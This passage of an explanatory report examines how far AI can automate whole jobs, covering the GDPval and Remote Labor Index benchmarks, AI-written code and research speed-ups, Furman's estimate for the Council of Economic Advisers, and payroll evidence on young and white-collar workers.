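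Rules on driverless trucks differ between states. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that California issued its first permits to test heavy driverless trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, had sued the state to have the new rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). A union win could keep drivers in Californian cabs for years, much as Medicare's rule keeps radiologists reading scans, but it would not stop companies from running driverless trucks across Texas.

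### What else differs between the two occupations

Employers in both fields say they can't find enough people. A hospital that can't hire a radiologist has to make patients wait, because it can't bill Medicare for a scan that only software has read, but a carrier that can't find a driver for the El Paso run can buy a driverless truck. Unfilled jobs are a sign of strong demand, and they are also a reason to automate where the law allows a machine to do the work. For now, driverless trucks are probably filling vacancies more often than they are displacing drivers.

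The Effective Altruism Forum post *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that radiology is a bad guide to other work because few occupations have all of its protections. Customers cannot legally hire anyone but a radiologist, and a competitor that took the legal risk of replacing radiologists would still have to pay them and would probably face lawsuits. A marketing analyst's job may contain as many connected tasks as a radiologist's, but a company can act on an analysis that nobody has signed.

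Radiologists and long-haul drivers also differ in how long they train, how fast demand for their work is growing and how easily someone else can take over their remaining tasks. Two occupations can't show which of these differences matters most. The outcome that Imas predicts for trucking hasn't happened yet. If long-haul employment falls in the next few years, driverless trucks could be the cause, but so could a slump in freight. Gans makes a similar point about treating radiologists as the canary in the coal mine, since a canary can die of something other than gas.

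Comparing people within one occupation would remove some of these problems. Radiologists who read scans remotely all night have the same licence, insurers and legal liability as those who perform procedures and meet patients. If connected tasks protect radiologists, AI should reduce hiring of night readers first. If the law protects them, hiring for both groups should not fall until the payment rule changes.

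## How much of a whole job can AI do now?

When an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote, most of the information is in the client's request and the company's price list. AI now does this kind of work well. But the job also includes finding out what the client needs, remembering in June what the two sides agreed in March, and fixing the problem if the quote was wrong. The best-known tests of AI on paid work use ready-made tasks, so they measure these parts of the job poorly or not at all.

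### Two tests of paid work

The quote is a task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of work in 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a written request and often some files (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). To score an AI on 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare its work with the professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

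*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, mostly from experienced Upwork freelancers who sold samples of their past work. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care firm. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

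| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time a professional needs | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Experts rate the AI's work as good as the professional's or better | The same, and a reasonable client would accept it |
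| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Newest score against professionals | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| What it leaves out | Physical work, talking to people, private data and software, unwritten knowledge | Physical work, dealing with clients, teamwork, results that take time to judge |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports the newest GDPval score, in which graders preferred the professional's work in about 15 percent of comparisons. This doesn't show that AI can do 85 percent of an account manager's job. The graders agree with each other only 71 percent of the time. When GPT-5 lost a comparison in the original study, other experts most often called its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29 percent of these losses as bad or worse, including about 3 percent that would have been catastrophic, such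 as a wrong diagnosis.

Later models have probably scored higher. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models on GDPval tasks by comparing them with each other. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had 1866 points, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, had 1730. On the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer the newer model's work about two times in three. The ranking has no human baseline, so it doesn't measure how either model compares with professionals.

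Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly from a low start, partly because the agents' set-up improved. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a separate AI critic that sent work back for revision, and Fable 5 had $150 a project, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent after the developers had made major improvements to the set-up, so much of the later rise probably comes from better models. Anthropic has since released two successors to Fable 5, so 15.8 percent probably understates what AI could do by December.

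### Why the two scores are so far apart

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes the low scores on the Remote Labor Index partly to AI's weakness at visual work and partly to the length of the freelance projects, which take about four times as long. The July results support only the first explanation. AI did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. It could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but it struggled with some work that skilled people do quickly, such as transcribing music. Mertens and colleagues had similarly found that success on text tasks fell only slightly as tasks got longer.

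At launch, AI agents did best at audio editing, logos, report writing and simple data visualisations. They did badly when they had to look at a result and correct it, as in architecture or game development. Nearly half of the AI deliverables were of poor quality and more than a third were incomplete, including one video that ran 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The projects that AI completed were also cheap. Manus, the best agent, finished 2.5 percent of the projects, but clients had paid only $1,720 for those, or 1.2 percent of the $143,991 they had paid for all of them.

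The Remote Labor Index also tests a larger share of a job than GDPval does. Its projects are a large part of a freelancer's job, because clients already hand over work that they can describe to an outsider. A GDPval task such as preparing a quote is a much smaller part of an account manager's job. GDPval covers more occupations, but the Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring full automation of the work it samples.

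### What happens when the instructions are incomplete

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much GPT-5's success depended on detailed prompts. They cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out information such as where to find a figure in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. They report that GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. At work, someone has to supply that context, often a manager or the worker who would otherwise have done the task.

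Newer models handle this better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model released in September 2026 fills routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the result. On AutomationBench, which tests multi-step work in business software, it scored 41.4 percent, against 18.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is closer to office work than a single request with all the files attached, but somebody else still chooses the task.

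Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can keep track of a client over several months. Each task ends when the AI delivers its files, nobody changes the request partway through, and the AI doesn't have to remember why a colleague rejected the same idea last year. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would show only that AI is a very good assistant for isolated tasks, and that workers would spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

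### How much time checking takes

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert saves by trying AI first. A GDPval task took an expert 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5 took less than 5. Checking its work took 109 minutes. If the expert rejected the result, they did the whole task by hand. The expected time is therefore

AI time + checking time + (1 − *w*) × 404

where *w* is the share of results that the expert accepts. The first row below uses GPT-5's 39 percent. The other rows show what would happen if AI improved but checking took just as long.

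| Share of results accepted | Checking | Redoing rejected work | Total, including AI time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 109 minutes | 246 minutes | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 85% | 109 minutes | 61 minutes | 174 minutes | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 109 minutes | 0 | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

An AI that never failed would still leave the expert with 27 percent of the original work. If demand had an elasticity of 0.5, the headcount formula would give about 52 experts for every 100 before, even though each of them still had an essential task. The 109 minutes may be too high, because graders needed that long when they saw a task for the first time. A supervisor who reads similar reports every week would be faster. The calculation also leaves out the cost of mistakes that the expert misses.

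AI can do some of the checking, but not reliably enough to replace people on visual work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9 percent of the freelance projects, while human judges had accepted only 6.3 percent. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing AI systems than for deciding whether to accept a piece of work.

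### Software and AI research

Software development is the occupation where AI has taken over most of the central task, writing code. According to company figures in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026, and developers reviewed all of it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

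These figures are compatible because they count different things. Suppose an engineer asks AI for a change, notices that the 500 lines it writes mishandle refunds, and tells it to fix them. AI has written every line, but the change still needed a person. DeepMind counted only about one change in eight as needing no such help. Like an exposure score, the percentage of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how many engineers a company can do without.

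As coding got faster for a team in Google's Office of the CTO, its bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it and fitting it together. In a Google Cloud post, one member recalls a change so large that no single reviewer could understand it. The team tried to split it up but could not merge the pieces separately because they depended on one another. This is one team's experience, but it is the same problem as the 109 minutes of checking, made worse by the need for all the pieces to work together.

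#### Does faster coding speed up research?

DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress by October. But in a November 2026 assessment that drew on Anthropic's internal data, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic kept private most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

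The two companies may really differ, but they also used different measures. DeepMind tracked an internal index of its models' abilities, while METR looked at well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best. Neither figure measures the share of a researcher's job that AI can do.

Thomas Kwa of METR, in a personal analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, considers how other work limits the gains from automating coding. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every experiment needs both in fixed amounts. If AI cut coding time to zero, they could do at most twice as much research. If coding had taken 80 percent of their time, the limit would be five times as much. A company whose code output rises by more than the limit must also be speeding up the other work, or else much of the extra code is worth little. One participant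 in the discussion of Kwa's analysis described the second case, in which their team could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

Partial automation matters despite these limits. In May 2026 METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully. METR also thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. If AI doubles the pace of research but every project still needs a researcher, the occupation survives, and the laboratory produces as much as if it had hired many more people.

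### A Council of Economic Advisers with ten people

The economist Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017. In October 2026 he told Axios that, given a choice between 20 staff with current or future doctorates and today's AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Furman (2026) replied to objections from many friends and former colleagues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He thinks that about ten people with AI could do most of what the Council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it.

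He bases this on two jobs he has held there. As a junior staffer in the 1990s, he tracked economic data, wrote short memos, and helped draft reports and speeches. He believes AI could do 95 percent of this work under the direction of senior people. The other 5 percent was accompanying the chair on trips and once finding him a new tie. As chair, Furman spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress, and talking to other economists. He doesn't think AI can do that job, and says the reason isn't a difference in ability between his younger and older selves.

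Furman's junior job sounds a lot like a series of GDPval tasks. Senior economists decided what they needed, and he sent them an analysis or a draft. The estimate is therefore in line with the test results, but nobody has run the Council with ten people, and Furman is judging from memory how much of its work was like this. He has also built an AI system that turns a short prompt into an economics paper in two to ten hours, and he considers the results decent.

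Some critics answered that AI could replace the chair more easily than the staff. Furman replies that the chair's tasks are the ones that need a person. He raises a stronger objection himself, that reproducing what the Council did is easier than working out what it should do next. The reports from his time there depended on the staff's ideas and initiative, and a list of finished reports doesn't show the topics they proposed or talked him out of. Furman would expect the ten remaining people to talk constantly with economists inside and outside government, to get new ideas and have their own challenged. People who were not on the payroll would then do some of the work that 25 colleagues used to do.

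Another difficulty is where the ten would come from. Furman says he would not be the person he is without his years as a junior staffer. If the Council stopped hiring juniors, it could rely for a while on economists trained elsewhere, but if universities and banks stopped hiring them too, fewer people would learn to tell good analysis from bad.

Furman also warns against applying the estimate to similar-looking offices. The National Economic Council, where he also worked, hires much the same kind of junior staff as the Council of Economic Advisers, but its junior staff spend much of their time running meetings, building coalitions and getting agencies to carry out policies. He thinks most of them are probably safer from AI than even some senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers.

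### Where the remaining work lies

In office work that produces a document, spreadsheet or program, most of the tasks left to people now come before or after production. People decide what is worth doing and find out what the client or the president wants. Afterwards, they check the result, persuade others to act on it and take responsibility for it. In visual work such as architecture, people still do much of the production too, although AI's share of completed projects rose more than sixfold in less than a year.

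The work at either end can also shrink. OpenAI's communications team used GPT-5.5 to analyse six months of requests for speakers and build a system for scoring their risk, so that an AI agent could handle the low-risk ones and pass the others to a person. These requests are written and can wait, so they are easier to sort than the calls in Garicano's call-centre example. When GPT-6 Astra asks for a missing detail, the person answers one question instead of writing a complete brief.

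Better AI does less to replace people in tasks that depend on who does them. A congressional committee wants testimony from the Council's chair because the chair holds the office, but the Council needs only one chair whether it employs ten people or 35.

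## Do employment records show lost tasks or lost jobs?

Furman's estimate that ten people with AI could do most of the work of 35 is a forecast about headcount. Employers have had ChatGPT and its successors for four years, long enough for such changes to start appearing in employment records. But headcounts are hard to interpret because AI can affect an exposed occupation in several ways.

| What happens | Mix of tasks | Number of workers |
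|---|---|---|
| People keep the bottleneck tasks, and demand grows enough | Changes | Steady or rising |
| People keep the bottleneck tasks, but demand grows too little | Changes | Falls |
| AI does the bottleneck tasks too | Few tasks left for people | Falls towards zero |
| Employers hardly use AI | Stays the same | Steady or rising |

An occupation may keep its workers because it has strong bottlenecks or because its employers have not adopted AI yet, and it may lose workers even though its bottleneck tasks remain. Economists need to observe tasks as well as jobs to tell these cases apart.

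### Tasks and jobs inside the same companies

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied both lost tasks and lost jobs at publicly traded companies, using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job advertisements from the years up to 2023. They used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from the profiles of employees who had built AI systems at these companies. One JPMorgan employee, for example, described work on models that forecast risk and fraud in lending. The team then used software to compare the meaning of each use with O\*NET's task descriptions, and counted a task as exposed if the match was among the closest 5 percent.

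This measure can give the same occupation different exposure at different companies, unlike the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. JPMorgan's fraud detection matched tasks that accountants do, and Walmart's pricing and supply-chain systems matched the work of retail buyers.

The tasks did change. When a task's exposure at a company was one standard deviation higher, the company's job advertisements mentioned the skills for that task about 2 percent less often over the next five years. The estimate compares tasks in the same occupation at the same company in the same year, so a bad year for the company can't explain the result. Advertisements for claims adjusters became much less likely to mention skills for reviewing documents and investigating claims.

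To predict what this does to jobs, Hampole and colleagues calculate mean exposure and concentration for each occupation, much as Schmidt and colleagues did with patents. If its tasks have exposures *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, and importance weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that add up to 1, then

mean exposure *m* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

concentration *C* = *w*₁(*e*₁ − *m*)² + *w*₂(*e*₂ − *m*)² + …

If machines do three of ten equal tasks completely, *m* is 0.3 and *C* is 0.21. If they do 30 percent of every task, *m* is still 0.3 but *C* is zero. In the model, a higher *m* has a displacement effect and a productivity effect, and employment falls if the displacement effect is larger. A higher *C* always raises employment because workers move their time to other tasks, as in the focus effect.

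Testing this is difficult because companies don't adopt AI at random. For example, they may build it for jobs they struggle to fill. Hampole and colleagues therefore used differences in where companies had recruited in the past. If State Street hires mostly from Boston University and BNY Mellon mostly from Wharton, and Boston University starts producing more AI graduates, then AI becomes cheaper to adopt at State Street for reasons unrelated to its need for analysts.

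Over five years, a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure reduced an occupation's share of its company's jobs by about 14.5 percent, while a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are analysts, the exposure effect alone would reduce their share from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent, and the company would have to grow by about 17 percent to keep all 100.

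Mean exposure and concentration usually rise together, with a correlation of about 0.67. An occupation with mean exposure one standard deviation higher would therefore typically have concentration about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher. If the two effects add up, its share would fall by about 9.5 percent, so moving time to other tasks would offset roughly a third of the loss.

Companies that adopted AI increased their revenue, profits and employment, which offset much of the remaining loss. Within companies, well-paid occupations with high exposure lost about 3.1 percent of their employment relative to the least exposed occupations, but their share of employment across the economy rose slightly because they were more common at growing companies. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2 percent of their share of employment over five years. Food preparation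 workers also lost share, though AI did hardly any of their tasks, because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly.

Restrepo's warning about firms that automate applies to this growth, since a company can expand by taking customers from its rivals. Hampole and colleagues compare occupations and companies with each other, so they can't tell whether AI raised or lowered total employment. They also miss AI that companies bought from suppliers rather than built themselves. The AI they studied mostly predates chatbots and consisted largely of systems for forecasting, recommendations and fraud detection. If chatbots and AI agents take over tasks more evenly across a job, average exposure will rise with less concentration to offset it, and these estimates would imply larger losses.

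### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on generative AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a firm that runs payroll for companies with over 26 million US workers. The August 2026 update follows the same companies, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by the β score from *GPTs are GPTs*, divides them into five groups, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

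| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed groups | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

By June 2026, the more exposed occupations had 89 young workers for every 100 they had in 2022, and the less exposed occupations had 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19 percent gap, since 89 is 19 percent below 110. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

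The gap has little effect on total employment because these companies employ few people of this age. About 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups, so a gap of 21 percentage points amounts to 12 of every 100 young workers. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the gap amounts to less than 1.2 percent of all workers sampled.

Most of the gap comes from hiring. Employers hired fewer young people in exposed occupations, but young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell at least as much there as in other occupations. Base pay changed similarly in exposed and unexposed jobs. In Autor and Thompson's theory, this could happen if AI took over some hard tasks and some easy ones, so that the effects on pay cancelled out. Or employers may just be slow to change salaries.

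The study comes closest to separating lost tasks from lost jobs when it compares occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude. In some occupations people mostly delegate tasks to Claude, while in others they mostly collaborate with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of delegation. Collaboration had no clear effect on these workers and went with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

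### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher borrowing costs could have reduced hiring over the same period. Critics also suspect that companies hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, at companies in the data since 2018.

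| Adjusted for | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| The occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| How much of the work people do from home | −15.2 |
| The share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

By this test, interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Occupations sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs.

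Over-hiring explains part of the earlier rise and fall. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to unexposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, but that gain had disappeared by November 2022. If companies had only been undoing their pandemic hiring, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations hardly changes the result.

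Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remaining 9.1 points are only weakly distinguishable from chance. With all three adjustments, the gap could well be due to chance. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 percent graduates. If something else has damaged the job market for recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment removes a part of the gap that AI didn't cause. But if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. It isn't possible to tell from the data which is right, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

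A general hiring slowdown could also hit exposed young workers hardest, because many of them need a degree and so would be looking for their first job at 22 or later, during the slowdown. However, the study finds a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

It is less clear how far the result applies beyond ADP's customers. The sample has many large companies and many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. The two sources differ most in education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers in the survey gained jobs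 faster than others. Changes to the Census Bureau's population estimates explain part of the difference. The 19 percent figure is therefore better evidence about young office workers than about young workers in general.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, calls the evidence inconclusive and says claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

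### The missing white-collar jobs

A second estimate covers office workers of all ages. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the US was missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

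The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". An employer can shrink this way without dismissing anyone. In October 2026, 2.1 percent of US workers quit their jobs. If an office of 100 people lost workers at that rate every month and replaced only half of them, it would have about 88 people after a year.

The size of the shortfall depends on the trend line. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the trend after 2019 even without AI, for example because the workforce was ageing, nearly half of the 1.5 million shortfall would disappear. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The fall of 700,000 since 2023 doesn't depend on a trend line, but it began just as both of those things were happening.

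Broader measures show little sign of mass job loss. Chicago Booth Review reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, but argues that it is changing work without eliminating whole occupations. Amodei has warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, but the unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October 2026. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that employers laid off or discharged only 1 percent of workers that month, close to a historic low.

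Job openings rose most in fields that seem vulnerable to AI. Finance and insurance had 162,000 more than in September, and professional and business services had 108,000 more. One month of openings is weak evidence of a recovery, especially since the rate of hiring didn't change. AI also makes it easier to write job ads, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers may now post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

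Low layoffs and high youth exposure can occur whether tasks or jobs are being lost. A company whose accountants now do different tasks would report almost no layoffs, and so would one that needs fewer accountants but lets the number fall as people leave. However, a study of unemployment claims in California found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs, which suggests that not all the adjustment happens through hiring.

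### Why entry-level jobs may go first

Junior jobs tend to contain fewer bottleneck tasks. A new analyst gathers figures and drafts a memo, while a senior colleague decides what to ask and checks the answer. AI that can gather the figures and draft the memo leaves the analyst with little to do, as Furman found when he compared his own first and last jobs at the Council.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on *codified knowledge*, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, and *tacit knowledge*, which they pick up through practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. After they adjusted for the share of graduates, the second pattern was statistically clear but the first no longer was.

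Employers may also cut entry-level jobs first because it is easier. Not hiring a graduate costs nothing, while dismissing a ten-year employee means paying severance and losing what that person knows. Employers would therefore cut the graduate's job first even if AI could do the same share of both jobs. Payroll records can't distinguish this explanation from the one about bottleneck tasks, although the link to how people use Claude favours the bottleneck explanation.

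In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, according to the Burning Glass and RAISE US report. For example, if the average were 40 advertisements in 100, the share would have fallen to about 37 to 39. This change is much smaller than the payroll gap, but a share doesn't reflect a fall in hiring that affects everyone equally.

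#### What happens to the supply of senior workers

Junior work also trains people for senior work. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy in which people must spend the first half of their careers on junior tasks before they can do senior ones. Machines can do only the junior tasks, so junior pay falls to whatever the machine costs. Senior pay rises, because cheaper junior work makes senior work more productive.

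Suppose juniors earn $40,000 and seniors $60,000, and that young people value income from the second half of their careers two-thirds as much as income from the first half. The model's pay equations then give these results.

| Cost of a machine that does a junior's work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too expensive to use | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
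| $36,000 | $36,000 | $64,400 | $78,900 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $95,200 | $83,500 |

With the $36,000 machine, the career pays slightly more in total, but more of the money comes later. Some people therefore choose other work, and a generation later the economy has fewer experienced workers. Asriyan and colleagues prove that when the saving is small enough, this lowers long-run output. Their result extends Acemoglu and Restrepo's point about so-so technologies, since a machine that costs only slightly less than a junior worker can also leave the economy with fewer senior workers later. The machine in the last row, however, saves enough to make the career more attractive.

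People who are already senior gain in both cases because they never took the lower starting pay, so any policy that stopped the loss of output would hurt somebody.

Asriyan and colleagues' evidence comes from industrial robots. US industries in which robots mostly took over junior tasks lost more jobs than other industries, their workforces grew older, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. The ADP records match this only partly so far. Young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen, but their starting pay has not fallen relative to other jobs, even though it falls in the model. This suggests that employers are offering fewer jobs, whereas in the model young people turn away from careers that pay too little at the start. In both cases, young people miss the experience they would have gained in a first job.

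### What payroll records can't see

A payroll record lists a job title, a salary and an employer. If an accountant stops preparing tax returns and spends the time advising clients, the record doesn't change. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, used a household survey and an employer survey to look for such shifts in US workers' tasks. Since language models arrived, workers with high AI exposure have become less likely to find a job or switch to a new one, compared with other workers. But they have become more likely to change what they do within their current job. The first two rows of the opening table predict this pattern, and headcounts alone would not show the changes within jobs.

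Payroll data also provide little information about hours. Suppose an office employs ten analysts for 40 hours a week each. If two leave and the other eight work 50 hours, headcount falls by 20 percent but total hours stay the same. Hampole and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found AI use lengthens working hours, whereas Ahn and Carollo find that AI's positive effect on hours has weakened markedly since language models arrived. The ADP study can't help resolve this because it counts full-time workers and uses base salaries, which leave out overtime and bonuses.

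A job that an employer never creates leaves no record. Researchers can estimate such losses only by comparing employment with a benchmark such as a past trend or a less exposed occupation, and the comparison can mislead. Suppose 57 of every 100 young workers start in exposed occupations and 43 in others, and then three people take jobs in the second group instead of the first. Employment falls by 5 percent in the exposed occupations and rises by 7 percent in the others. Exposed employment has then fallen by about 11 percent relative to the others, even though everyone is still working.

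Some of the 19 percent gap probably arose because young people took jobs in less exposed occupations instead of exposed ones. If all the growth in less exposed occupations came from such young people, about 2 in 100 would be without work, far fewer than the 12 in 100 that the gap implies. That is an extreme assumption, since older workers' employment in less exposed occupations grew too. If young people's employment had grown by 6 percent, as it did for workers of all ages, about 8 more in 100 would have jobs.

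The ADP sample also follows a fixed set of companies, nearly all with ten or more employees, so it misses people who join a start-up or work for themselves. New kinds of work are slow to appear in employment records in general, a problem that Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes for jobs that emerge from new technologies.

Finally, ADP removes company names, so researchers can't check whether the companies that stopped hiring young people are the ones using AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most Claude use per worker, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. States that use Claude heavily probably also have more technology and finance companies, so the comparison is some evidence that AI contributed, but it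 doesn't rule out a slump in those industries.

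## Does large displacement require whole jobs to be automated?

If AI has reduced employment so far, it has done so mostly by slowing hiring, and the affected occupations still employ millions of people. People who don't expect much worse often argue that AI can rarely do a whole job, and that most workers will keep their jobs until it can.

If every job contains a task that only a person can do, someone will go on doing each job, but that could be ten people or a hundred. The number depends on how workers use the time that AI frees and on what customers buy. Nobody then loses a job to partial automation if workers use that time to do the human task better or for more customers, and customers buy enough of the extra work to pay for the time.

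### How many jobs would keep a human task?

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call a task *core* if AI has to take it over before it can fully automate the job. They suppose that AI does a share β of all tasks in the economy, scattered at random across jobs. The chance that it does any one core task is then β, so the chance that it does all τ core tasks in a job is β^τ.

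| Share of all tasks that AI does | Jobs fully automated, if each has 5 core tasks | Jobs fully automated, if each has 20 core tasks | Share of tasks left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost none | 50% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 10% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 1% |

If each job has 20 core tasks, AI could do 90 percent of everything people do at work, and 88 of every 100 jobs would still need a person. But those 88 jobs would contain only a tenth of the original work, which ten people could do if all tasks take equally long and output stays the same. Edhan and Hellman count a job as filled by a person as long as at least one core task is left, so the formula gives the number of jobs with some work remaining. Employment could be anywhere from 10 to 88 people for every 100 original jobs.

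The result also depends heavily on the number of core tasks, which is hard to measure. Bouquet and Sheffi counted 19 tasks in the median occupation, but many of them, such as the claims handler's monthly report, are not essential to the output.

When AI can do nearly all tasks, the share of jobs that still include a human task is roughly the average number of core tasks per job times the share of tasks AI can't do. If AI can't do 1 percent of tasks and jobs average five core tasks, about 5 percent of jobs remain. In Edhan and Hellman's model, total pay and the number of jobs at this stage fall in the same proportion, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not fall. It can rise while total pay falls towards zero. High pay in the remaining jobs is therefore not evidence that few jobs have been lost.

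#### If automation is clustered

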